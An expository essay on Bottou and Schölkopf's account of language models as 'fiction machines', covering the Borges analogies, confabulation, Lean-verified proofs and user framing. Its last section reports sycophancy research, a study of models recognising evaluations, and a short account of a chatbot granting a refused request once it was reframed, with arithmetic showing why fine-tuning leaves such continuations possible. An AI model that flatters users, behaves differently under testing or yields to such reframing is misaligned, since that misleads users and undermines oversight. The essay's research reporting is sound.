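# Léon Bottou's "Borges and AI" talks and the case for seeing language models as fiction machines

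## The talks, the paper and the two Borges stories

*Borges and AI* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2023) argues that enthusiasts and critics alike picture language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through science fiction. It proposes that the short stories of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges (1899–1986) offer a better picture. The paper describes a language model as a fiction machine, which continues stories coherently whether or not they match our world.

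Both authors build and study learning machines. Léon Bottou worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, NEC Labs, Microsoft Research and, from 2015, Meta's research laboratory FAIR. In 2026 he joined the Flatiron Institute, a centre for computational science in New York. Much of his research concerns stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, and how a machine could learn causes from data. Bernhard Schölkopf heads the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and also works on causality.

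### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The pieces, or tokens, are words and parts of words. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of a whole text:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and each factor is its probability given everything before it. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. After "The knight drew his", a good model gives "sword" a high probability, "breath" a lower one and "umbrella" almost none. The program will still occasionally draw "umbrella", and it then continues the story with the umbrella as part of it.

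The probabilities come from training. The program starts with arbitrary values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A learning algorithm runs the program on a passage of real text, checks what probability it gave to the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 if the right token was given one chance in two and 4.6 if it was given one in a hundred. Training repeats this step over an enormous body of text until the average error stops falling or the budget is spent. In *Intelligence artificielle*, the slides of a seminar he gave in Paris in February 2023, Bottou put the largest models of the time at close to a trillion parameters and their training data at a couple of terabytes.

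What the parameters come to hold is much less clear. In the German version of their paper (Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, 2023), Bottou and Schölkopf borrow an idea from the linguist Zellig Harris, who held that applying well-defined transformations to a limited stock of basic forms yields all the sentences of a language. These transformations include swapping one word, changing the tense, renaming the characters and retelling the text in another character's voice. Bottou and Schölkopf suggest that training uncovers both the forms and the transformations, and that it speeds up like a chain reaction. If two sentences in the data resemble each other in a way the algorithm already knows, the sentences around them may resemble each other in a new way that it can then learn. A chatbot might then answer a question by matching it to a learned pattern through several transformations and applying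 the same transformations to the pattern's continuation.

This is a conjecture about the mechanism, and they concede that nobody fully understands how the models encode text. The models' architecture is better known. Most large models are transformers (the name is a coincidence) with around a hundred layers, each containing around a hundred "attention heads", which adjust the representation of each token using the tokens around it.

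A freshly trained model only continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may well be a second question, as on an exam paper. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers add a marker that ends a turn, so that user and program write alternately into the same text. They also fine-tune the model by training it further on dialogues that people wrote or approved. In another part of fine-tuning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers so that the better-rated kind becomes more likely. The program still only continues a text, which contains its own earlier output and whatever the user typed.

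### "The Library of Babel"

Borges published both of the stories in 1941, in a collection named after the second of them, and reprinted them in *Ficciones* in 1944.

The narrator of "The Library of Babel" is an old librarian who is losing his sight and expects to die not far from the room where he was born. His universe is an endless library of hexagonal galleries. Every book has 410 pages, every page 40 lines and every line about 80 characters, in an alphabet of 25 signs: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. Nearly all of the books are gibberish because, as a librarian of genius worked out long ago, the shelves hold every possible combination of the signs, and no two books are the same. At 80 characters a line, a book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits.

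Any text that fits into 410 pages is on a shelf somewhere in the Library. This includes the Library's true catalogue, thousands of false ones, proofs that the false ones are false, and a proof that the true one is false. It also includes an accurate account of how each reader will die. But the books have no helpful titles, and a librarian can learn about one book only from another, which countless others contradict.

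At first the discovery brings joy, since the solution to every problem must exist. People talk about the Vindications, books that each justify one person's deeds for all time and reveal that person's future. Thousands of librarians leave home to find their own. They quarrel in the corridors and strangle one another on the stairs, and some go mad. The Vindications do exist, and the narrator has seen two, about people who may live in the future. But a searcher has practically no chance of finding his own, or even a misleading version of it.

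The librarians then despair, and a group called the Purifiers wants to begin by getting rid of the worthless books. They walk into galleries with credentials that are not always forged, leaf through a volume in disgust and condemn whole walls of shelves. Later generations curse them for destroying millions of books. The narrator thinks the damage is overrated, because the Library is too large for people to shrink it noticeably and every lost book has several hundred thousand near copies that differ by a letter or a comma. (The number is actually higher, since changing a single character in a book of that length gives more than 31 million variants.) Other librarians search for the man who must once have read the book that is the key to all the rest. By the narrator's old age, suicides have become common, and young people in some regions kiss the pages of books they cannot read. He suspects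 that humanity is dying out and that the Library will outlast it.

Bottou and Schölkopf compare users of language models to characters in this story. Those who look to a chatbot for confirmation are like the seekers of Vindications, and those who try to remove unwanted stories from a model are like the Purifiers. The Library fits the model itself less well, because its shelves hold every string of letters, whereas a trained model gives almost all such strings practically no probability. The model's output is readable but has other problems, and the second story comes closer to describing it.

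### "The Garden of Forking Paths"

"The Garden of Forking Paths" is a spy story in the form of a confession. Yu Tsun, a Chinese former teacher of English, spies for Germany in England in 1916. He knows the name of the French town where the British have set up a new artillery park, but a British officer, Richard Madden, is close behind him and he has no way to get the name to Berlin. He finds Stephen Albert in the telephone directory and takes a train to the village where Albert lives. Albert is a scholar of China who happens to have spent years studying the work of Yu Tsun's great-grandfather, Ts'ui Pên.

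Ts'ui Pên had given up the governorship of Yunnan to write an immense novel and to build a labyrinth in which everyone would lose their way. He worked at this for thirteen years, until a stranger murdered him. His heirs never found a labyrinth, and the novel was a heap of contradictory drafts in which the hero dies in the third chapter and is alive in the fourth. Albert has worked out that the novel is the labyrinth and that its paths fork in time. In ordinary fiction, a character who faces several alternatives takes one and gives up the others, but in Ts'ui Pên's novel he takes all of them. Albert gives the example of Fang, who has a secret and decides to kill a stranger at his door. Fang may kill the stranger, the stranger may kill Fang, both may live, or both may die. All four happen in the novel, and each leads to further forks. Sometimes the paths meet again, so Yu Tsun may have come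 to Albert's house as an enemy in one past and as a friend in another.

Madden arrives. Yu Tsun assures Albert of his friendship and shoots him when Albert turns his back. Yu Tsun needed a victim with that name to tell his chief in Berlin which town to bomb. The newspapers report that a stranger named Yu Tsun has murdered Stephen Albert, the chief understands the report, and German planes bomb the town of Albert.

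Bottou and Schölkopf use Ts'ui Pên's book in their argument, not the espionage plot, because the book resembles how a language model writes. Each word added to the text rules out some continuations and becomes the starting point for others. A model's user can also go back to an earlier fork and take a different path, which no character in an ordinary novel can do.

### From the seminar to the fiction machine

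Bottou (2026) writes in *More news*, his page of dated posts, that the joint work began in mid-2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. He drew on Borges in public before the paper appeared, in a seminar at the Collège de France in Paris on 3 February 2023. The seminar covered the empirical successes and mathematical challenges of artificial intelligence, and he called the last of its three parts "The infinite library".

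Bottou reached the Library through a problem about evidence. The first part of the seminar dealt with *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved what certain simple learning machines can and cannot compute. Such proofs need an exact definition of the task, which exists for deciding whether a shape is all in one piece but not for deciding whether it represents a mouse. When researchers can't prove what a machine will do, they test it on examples it has not seen, but the results hold only while new examples resemble the old ones. Bottou illustrated this with a network that sorted coloured images of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. The colours were a misleading clue that worked well during training. The network got 84.3 percent right under those conditions and 10.1 percent once the link between colour and number had mostly reversed.

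Bottou doubted that training on everything would solve the problem, and argued that such a model is also very hard to assess. Nobody has a specification of intelligence to prove anything against, the test questions may already be in the training data, and the model's inner workings are too poorly understood to make up the difference. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. A model trained on everything people have written can produce, with some probability, anything people could have written, so one remarkable conversation proves little when the prompt helped to select it. He added that anecdotes mislead in both directions, whether they show a chatbot's blunders or its triumphs.

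The seminar slides present the Library, the Purifiers and the Vindications, but not "The Garden of Forking Paths" or the term "fiction machine". The paper "Borges and AI", posted to the preprint server arXiv on 27 September 2023 and revised a week later, adds both. It also sets out the complaint against science fiction and replaces the trained model of the slides with an idealised device that prints words on a tape, constrained only by narrative necessity, meaning whatever the story so far requires. Borges's stories, which in Paris had illustrated a caution to fellow researchers about weak evidence, frame the whole paper.

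The German version, *Borges und die Künstliche Intelligenz*, followed on 18 December 2023. To help newspaper readers, Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) added an explanation that psychologists use the word "confabulation" for the false memories with which people fill gaps in what they remember. They also cite Borges's preface, where he calls it a waste of effort to spread over five hundred pages an idea that takes a few minutes to explain aloud. He instead pretended that the book already existed and wrote a summary of it, which is how he could describe Ts'ui Pên's novel without writing it.

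In 2024 Bottou gave a keynote, *The Fiction Machine*, at the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) Conference on Mathematics of Data Science. The abstract (Bottou, 2024) does not mention Borges. Bottou keeps the idea of a machine that continues stories and asks mathematical questions about it: how to define it rigorously, what it can compute, how it compares with logic, and whether anyone can use it to draw conclusions about our world when nothing ties its output to what is true there. Two of the three challenges at the end of the Paris seminar had called for mathematical theory, and the keynote returned to that theory after the paper had mostly left it out. Bottou and Schölkopf's web page, also titled *Borges and AI*, links to the keynote as "a more technical perspective".

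"Borges and AI" is the title of the paper but, as far as the record shows, not of any of the talks. Bottou's list of his most significant lectures, *Talks*, includes "The Fiction Machine" but no title that mentions Borges. He also lectured on "Open questions in AI" in September 2024, according to the programme of Harvard CMSA's *CMSA Mathematics and Machine Learning Program Opening Workshop* (2024), but that title is too general to be evidence that he discussed Borges.

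Bottou and Schölkopf reused the keynote's title for *The Fiction Machine* (2025), a short position paper published that April in the society's magazine, SIAM News. It restates the earlier argument and adds two themes, which Bottou calls "the curse of alignment" and "the machine within the machine". Bottou and Schölkopf object that developers put great effort into eliminating hallucinations and overlook how much intelligence depends on making things up. To understand a historical battle, for instance, one has to imagine the general choosing differently or the weather being better, and most people fill in such scenes from what they have read, including novels. Bottou had already used this example in a December 2023 post, but the article goes further and concludes that humans are fiction machines too.

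Two of Bottou's appearances came after he moved to the Flatiron Institute. In March 2026 he was a guest on *Brave New World*, a podcast hosted by New York University professor Vasant Dhar. The other was a symposium talk for the New York Academy of Sciences. Its exact date is uncertain, but the announcement mentions that he joined the institute in 2026, so it was written that year or later. The abstract is nearly the same as the one for the SIAM keynote, but in the last sentence Bottou now presents his questions as the outline of "a research program", whereas he had earlier called them useful for understanding human intelligence and society.

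## The idealised language model and its relation to truth

Bottou and Schölkopf define their ideal machine through a collection of everything people have written and any other text that a person could read and at least superficially understand. The collection includes prayers, web pages, dialogues and computer programs, in every language. A perfect language model is a machine that writes by drawing on this collection. Nobody can build one, but the idea helps identify which features of chatbots come from continuing text itself and would remain in a flawless program.

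### The tape and the random pick

The machine has a long paper tape with a few words already on it. It picks at random a place in the collection where the same words occur in the same order, then copies the word that follows them onto the end of the tape. Then it starts again with the longer text, and the next pick may land in a different book. Bottou and Schölkopf credit the mathematician Claude Shannon, who described a pen-and-paper version in 1948. Shannon's reader opens a book at random, chooses a letter, turns to another page, reads on until that letter appears again and writes down the letter after it.

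An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the tape reads "Behind the curtain she found a", and ten texts in the collection open with these words. Six continue with "door", three with "letter" and one with "coffin", so the machine prints "letter" with probability 0.3. In two of the three "letter" texts, the next word is "from". By the product rule used for whole texts, the machine writes "letter from" with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. This matches the direct count, since two of the ten texts continue with "letter from". The same holds for longer continuations, so picking a new matching text before every word gives the same probabilities as picking one text at the start and copying it out.

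If the machine prints "coffin", only one text still matches, and the machine can only copy it to the end. With any library of real books, this happens after a dozen words or so, because most sentences of that length occur only once. The imagined collection avoids the problem because it also holds the plausible texts that nobody has written, so there is still more than one way to continue.

The ideal machine becomes a chatbot the same way a trained model does, with a special keyword that ends a turn, like the "send" button in a messaging program. The next word then has to fit everything on the tape, whoever wrote it.

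### What "at random" means

The toy case works because ten is finite. Bottou and Schölkopf call their collection infinite, and "pick one at random" has no meaning for an infinite collection until someone specifies how probable each text is. The texts can't all be equally probable, because probabilities must sum to one, and infinitely many equal probabilities sum to either zero or infinity.

Proportions don't help either, because they depend on the order in which the texts are listed. Suppose infinitely many texts continue with "door" and infinitely many with "coffin". The proportion of "door" texts is half if we list the two kinds alternately, but two thirds if we list two "door" texts for every "coffin" text, even though both lists eventually include every text.

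One could reply that a reader has only one lifetime, so the texts a person could read are limited in length and finite in number. Giving each text an equal chance then makes mathematical sense, but the number of possible texts grows enormously with length, so nearly all of them are about as long as the limit allows. A word's probability would depend on how many ways the text could continue after it. The machine would almost never end a story before the limit, because only one possible text ends at any given point and a great many continue.

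The repair is to give each text $x$ its own weight $\mu(x)$, with all the weights adding up to one. The probability of the next word $w$ after the text $s$ is then

$$P(w \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ begins with } sw} \mu(x)}{\sum_{x \text{ begins with } s} \mu(x)}$$

This is the toy calculation with weights instead of counts. The 2023 paper gives no weights, only a condition for belonging to the collection. In his 2024 keynote, Bottou called for a more rigorous definition and reworded the condition to require that a continuation make sense to "a meaningful fraction of the readers". In the later abstract for the New York Academy of Sciences, it must make sense "to readers".

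Bottou and Schölkopf's definition leaves open the weights of the texts in the collection, and how often a fiction machine is right depends on those weights. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are both readable, so both belong to the collection. If the weights follow what people write, "Canberra" will be much more probable in most contexts, because people who write about Australian government usually get the capital right. A machine with such weights prints many true sentences without checking any facts. A trained model gets its probabilities from human writing, so it also tends to print true sentences, along with the errors that people often repeat.

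### The Library as a picture of the collection

Borges's Library admits any string of signs, so it is a poor picture of a collection restricted to plausible texts. Shannon later estimated that a letter of English prose carries around one bit of information, whereas a free choice among 25 signs carries about 4.6 bits. By that estimate, roughly $2^{1{,}312{,}000}$ of the Library's $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ volumes are readable. A user of the perfect language model gets readable text every time, while a librarian who takes a book from the shelf has one chance in a number with more than 1.4 million digits of finding a readable one.

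The user can also type a few words and go directly to the texts that contain them, while the librarians have no such index. But there are still far too many readable volumes to search, and an index of opening words does not show which of them are true. The image of the library fits here because its shelves do not mark the true books and, as Bottou and Schölkopf observe, a model's output does not mark what is true or helpful either. If a user asks the model whether its last answer was correct, the reply is another unmarked continuation.

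### Narrative necessity and facts

Bottou and Schölkopf hold that neither truth nor intention plays a part in how the machine works, and that narrative necessity alone determines the next word. In a detective story, Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street, although no such man lived there. Juliet may be Shakespeare's heroine or a neighbour who loves cats, depending on the words already on the tape.

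Even fiction depends on facts about the real world. Bottou and Schölkopf cite "Truth in Fiction", a 1978 essay by the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that readers fill out a story with much of what they know about the world. One of Lewis's examples is that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, which the stories don't mention but readers can learn from a map of London. A machine that got this wrong would have written a worse Holmes story. An encyclopaedia article or an answer to a railway enquiry depends on even more facts, so the words that fit the narrative necessity are mostly also the true ones.

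A continuation can fit the story without being true when the story requires a detail that the text doesn't settle, or when the story itself is false. If the tape contains a travel guide to a country that doesn't exist, the machine will supply a capital, a climate and museum opening hours that fit the guide.

### Transformations and confabulations

Nobody can write out all the digits of π, but computers can approximate it. Bottou and Schölkopf ask whether a computer can similarly approximate the collection of all plausible texts. Their answer relies on Zellig Harris's basic forms and transformations, which would let a finite program represent a collection that no computer could store. For example, ten independent, optional changes to a single sentence produce 1,024 versions of it.

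The comparison with π has a weakness. Mathematicians have an exact definition of π, so they can prove how far an approximation is from it. Without a stated probability for each text, nobody can say how far a trained model is from the perfect one.

Harris's idea helps explain why a model that learns language well will also make things up. Take the sentence "Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo". It stays true if someone puts it into the passive or retells it in the voice of a soldier. It also stays true if Leipzig replaces Waterloo, since Napoleon lost there too, but it becomes false with Austerlitz, a battle he won. All of these versions are good English and would fit into a history book. A program can learn which substitutions keep a text plausible without learning which ones keep it true, although for a famous battle the training data will usually favour the right version.

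This is why Bottou and Schölkopf prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", following a 2023 blog post by the researcher Beren Millidge. A hallucination is a fault of perception, and a language model continuing text perceives nothing. They describe a model as borrowing facts that are "not always true" from its training data and filling the gaps with inventions that are "not always false". Leipzig and Austerlitz could both be such inventions. The same process produces correct and wrong answers, so there is no separate fault to fix.

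Real models also violate narrative necessity, for example by treating a character who died two chapters ago as alive. A closer approximation to the perfect language model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it could still put Napoleon's defeat at Austerlitz whenever that suited the story. If this picture is right, coherence and accuracy can improve separately, and fluency is weak evidence that a text is correct.

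### Battles that never happened

Bottou and Schölkopf describe fiction machines as tools for building theories of both real and imagined worlds, and their battle example shows why such theories need invention. Suppose a historian writes that an army lost because it rained. This implies that the army would have won in dry weather, but the archives contain no record of the dry battle because it never took place, so the historian has to imagine it. In his summary of the SIAM News article, Bottou makes the general claim that people understand the causal structure of true facts by making up alternatives and completing them with more fiction.

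The 2023 paper connects this with the forking paths. A history can never recount every decision that people could have made differently, so writer and reader fill in the missing branches from imagination and common sense. The user of a language model can fill them in mechanically by returning to an earlier fork, though time keeps passing for the user. Bottou and Schölkopf relate this to the "strong story hypothesis" of the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who thought that telling and understanding stories was central to human intelligence.

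The argument shows that someone who could not invent would understand little about causes, but not that a plausible invention is correct. To find out what dry weather would have changed, the historian must keep the armies' size, the ground and the generals' orders as they were, and alter only what depends on the weather. A machine that follows narrative necessity may alter other things as well. If novelists often make hesitant generals lose, the machine will tend to do the same, regardless of how hesitation affected real battles. Bottou's keynote left open whether such a machine can support conclusions about our world.

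Bottou names "the machine within the machine" as a theme of the article but does not define it there. His summary only includes an image with that name, between a paragraph on the tape and the one on battles.

### Truth in the training

The perfect language model has the collection without any training, but real models are trained, and one form of fine-tuning directly favours true answers. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make right answers more probable.

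A common version of this training also includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ would be

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take an invented case in which a model gives the correct product of 17 and 24, which is 408, three times in ten. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of the right answer grows by a factor of about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76.

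The claim that truth plays no role then holds only in a narrow sense. The finished model still draws one token after another without comparing the text with the facts. But the probabilities it draws from depend partly on which earlier answers were true and which were false during training. It is still accurate to say, in the language of "Borges and AI", that training has taught the model stories in which the sums are correct. However, a user deciding whether to rely on those sums learns more from how the model was trained than from the word "fiction".

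This kind of training is limited by what the checker can verify. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody tested, and no program can mark an essay on why an army lost.

### Stories with a proof checker

Developers can also leave the model as it is and check what it writes. Bottou and Schölkopf suggested in 2023 that people might have to build "more mundane verification machines" to compare the stories with train timetables and other inescapable facts. They left open whether something could exist between a fiction machine and a verification machine, or whether alignment techniques could turn one into the other. In a footnote, they hinted at their own view that, in science, proposing theories and trying to refute them "must remain distinct activities".

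Mathematics has since provided a less mundane example. A proof is a kind of text, so the collection of plausible texts contains valid proofs and also a great many that only look valid to a superficial reader. Lean, a proof assistant, separates them. A person or a program writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of how persuasive the writing is.

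PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the two parts worked together on a well-known problem about quantum computers. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and always give a value between 0 and 1. One example is $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, and flipping the third always changes it by 0.1. The influence of a bit is the square of this change, averaged over all inputs, so the fourth bit has influence 0.25 and the third has 0.01. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of the polynomial and $d$ its degree, however many bits there are. The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially fewer bits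 than an ordinary computer.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on the conjecture using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems, and Lean accepted the final version too.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. An earlier attempted solution, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, had seemed plausible but turned out to be fallacious.

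Both the model and the proof checker, Lean, were necessary. The model makes valid proofs common enough to find, and Lean establishes that they are valid. The Library of Babel contains every formal proof that fits into its books and alphabet, and a librarian with a proof checker could recognise one immediately, but he would almost never pull one off the shelf. If a model produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, the checker needs to check only about a thousand attempts to find one.

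Lean guarantees the theorem only as someone has written it in the formal language. People still have to read the definitions, decide whether they express the intended question, and work out what the result means. They can also make up a false story about a true theorem, as a language model can. Within days of the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

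People rely more on the checker as proofs get longer. Two weeks later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where certain functions connected with the prime numbers equal zero. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Printed in the format of Borges's Library, at 40 lines to a page, it would fill about 1,060 volumes.

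These proofs support the footnote about science. One program proposed each proof and a separate program accepted it, and people trust the result because of the second program. The word "mundane" fits less well now, since the checker certifies results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Training on checked answers also makes the two kinds of machine less distinct. A model that has learned from thousands of a checker's verdicts will more often be right when no checker is present, though it still can't certify its own answers. That improvement is at least part of the middle ground that Bottou and Schölkopf asked about.

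Either method works only where there is something to check against. A theorem can be checked against its axioms and a train time against a timetable, but there is no such reference for the story of the battle in dry weather. The stories that Bottou and Schölkopf value most for understanding causes are therefore also among the hardest to verify.

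## What the argument says about users and about alignment

Few people check a chatbot's answer against a source such as a timetable, and fewer use a proof checker. They mostly judge it by whether it sounds right, which depends on what they expected to hear. In Borges's "The Library of Babel", a librarian has practically no chance of finding his Vindication, the book that would justify his life. Bottou and Schölkopf write that finding one with a chatbot is "far easier and yet equally vain".

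### How the user sets the role

The tape holds both the user's words and the program's, and the next word has to fit them all. If a user quizzes a chatbot in the tone of a teacher who expects little of the class, the likely continuation is a weak student's answer, because the other speaker in such texts is usually a weak student. That answer also gives the teacher a reason to keep the tone. Bottou's seminar slides recommend writing instead like a student addressing a highly respected professor. This may get better answers, though they may be pompous and still wrong.

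One can write this as a sum over the characters $r$ who might be speaking:

$$P(w \mid s) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\, P(w \mid s, r)$$

The user's wording in the text $s$ changes the first factor, the probability of each character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the character is either an expert who answers correctly 90 percent of the time or a weak student who does so 30 percent of the time. If a neutral question makes the expert 80 percent likely, the model is right 78 percent of the time. If a scornful question cuts that to 30 percent, the model is right 48 percent of the time. A wrong answer to the scornful question also goes onto the tape and raises the probability of the weak student from 70 to 94 percent. The next answer is then right only about a third of the time, although the knowledge stored in the program hasn't changed.

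Users' other expectations also shape the answers they get. A user who seems to wonder whether the machine is sentient gets answers that draw on the science fiction in the training data. Someone looking for bugs finds them, and someone who hopes that organic white rice is healthier than regular brown rice is soon reassured. Bottou and Schölkopf add that such delusions reinforce one another. People who credit the model with encyclopaedic knowledge and flawless logic take its vindications seriously, and these make it look wiser.

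Tests of fine-tuned chatbots have not given much support to the teacher and student example. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put 2,410 factual questions to models from four families under 162 different roles. Overall, the models were no more accurate with a role than without one. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, and GPT-4o got 80.8 percent right when they were very polite and 84.8 percent when they were very rude. Fifty questions are too few to recommend rudeness, but the rude versions did not make the model answer like a weak student. Fine-tuning is a likely reason, since it makes one character, the helpful assistant, so probable that the user's tone has little effect on which character the model writes.

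Framing seems to matter more when a model is asked about machines like itself. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* mentions a finding that models attribute more consciousness to a system if the prompt describes it as identical to themselves, which fits the role-setting account.

Another experiment fits it less well. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, adjusted a model's internal features associated with deception and role-play. If claims to have experiences were acting, suppressing these features should have made such claims rarer, but they became much more frequent. This doesn't show that the model experiences anything. Developers often train chatbots to deny being conscious, so the denial may be the acted part. The result still counts against the simplest account, in which the question just calls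 up a robot from science fiction.

### Models that agree with their users

The broader claim, that chatbots confirm what people already think, has much better support. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. They argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right one if it had been wrong. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases, switching from a wrong answer to the right one in 44 percent of all cases and from the right answer to a wrong one in 15 percent. Rebuttals with a citation were the most likely to produce wrong answers. A user who knows the answer can therefore correct the model fairly easily, but a mistaken user can also make it repeat the mistake.

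Personal advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses with people's. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they found that responses from 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than human responses did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The models' responses also supported the writer in about half of the Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

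Cheng and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Borges's librarians similarly hoped to find Vindications, books that would justify what they had done.

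These experiments establish that models produce vindications, but not that continuing a text causes them. People like agreement, so fine-tuning on their ratings could have the same effect. Testing models without fine-tuning should help separate the two causes, but two such tests have given conflicting results. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that Anthropic's models echoed users' opinions about as often before reinforcement learning from human feedback as after it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) then ran the test on OpenAI's models and gave the result in the title, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*.

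Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Bottou and Schölkopf note that many "invisible participants" influence what a chatbot writes, and in this case they included millions of users who gave a thumbs-up.

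### From anecdotes to experiments

A researcher who chats with a model is also a user, and can find vindications too. Bottou explained the resulting problem with evidence by asking how people decide to trust a taxi driver. They could inspect the wiring of the driver's brain, or they could check the driving test, the taxi licence and the police record. The record is useful because people know a lot about people. An entry about too much beer helps them judge a human driver but not a robot.

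Bottou thought neither approach worked for language models, because intelligence has no specification, the test questions may be in the training data, and the inner workings are obscure. That left only anecdotes, and hopeful and sceptical users would each get the model to produce what they expected.

The sycophancy studies avoid part of this problem by measuring something narrower than intelligence, which nobody can specify. They count how often a model gives up a correct answer when contradicted, over hundreds of prompts fixed in advance. Recent mathematics avoids the overlap between training and test data, because no proof of an open conjecture can be in the training data. A proof that Lean accepts is also valid however the user worded the prompt. A single proof of this kind is therefore much stronger evidence than a single remarkable conversation.

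General tests of ability have more serious problems. Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair. One difficulty is that a test is also a text that can set a role, so a prompt that reads like an exam may lead the model to play a character taking one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly identify the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

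Anecdotes also sometimes reveal problems that measurements miss. Some expert testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o behaved slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good.

### The two kinds of Purifier

Bottou and Schölkopf see two groups working on the fiction machine. The smaller one holds that some ideas are so heinous that nobody should express them, even in fiction, and Bottou and Schölkopf grant that it often has compelling reasons. The larger one wants a useful service tied to the real world. Their examples of what this group wants are hard to object to. A customer service agent should not pick arguments with customers, an automated travel agent should not send people to resorts that exist only in novels, and a military system should not fire real missiles at imaginary threats.

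They nevertheless think that both groups are working against the machine's nature. Fine-tuning makes an unwanted continuation less likely, but other stories can always lead back to it. They ask the reader to imagine a novel that opens with the robotic answer of a character whom the Purifiers have forced to comply. Many such novels would end in revolt. In their example, a small chatbot refused a request, then granted it after the user presented it as a way to help someone.

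The earlier formula for training with a reward and a penalty shows why this can work: training can make a continuation extremely rare, but never impossible. If acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and unwanted ones 0, with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the weight of an acceptable answer relative to an unwanted one by about 22,000. If half the original model's answers were unwanted, about one in 22,000 is unwanted after training. But a user may find a story after which the original model would have given the unwanted answer 9,999 times in 10,000. Even after perfect training, the model would still give that answer 31 percent of the time.

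The other method is to remove texts before training. Bottou's slides call the effect of Borges's Purifiers "a drop in the ocean", which is true of a library with several hundred thousand near copies of every book. But real training data is finite, and filtering it can work. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted relearning the removed material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. They could still use such information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to continue a story about it.

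Developers can also add texts. The forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* recommends training a model from the start on many clearly marked examples of good behaviour, and discusses *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Maini, Goyal and colleagues. With their combination of filtering, rewriting and labelling, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, down from 38.8 percent.

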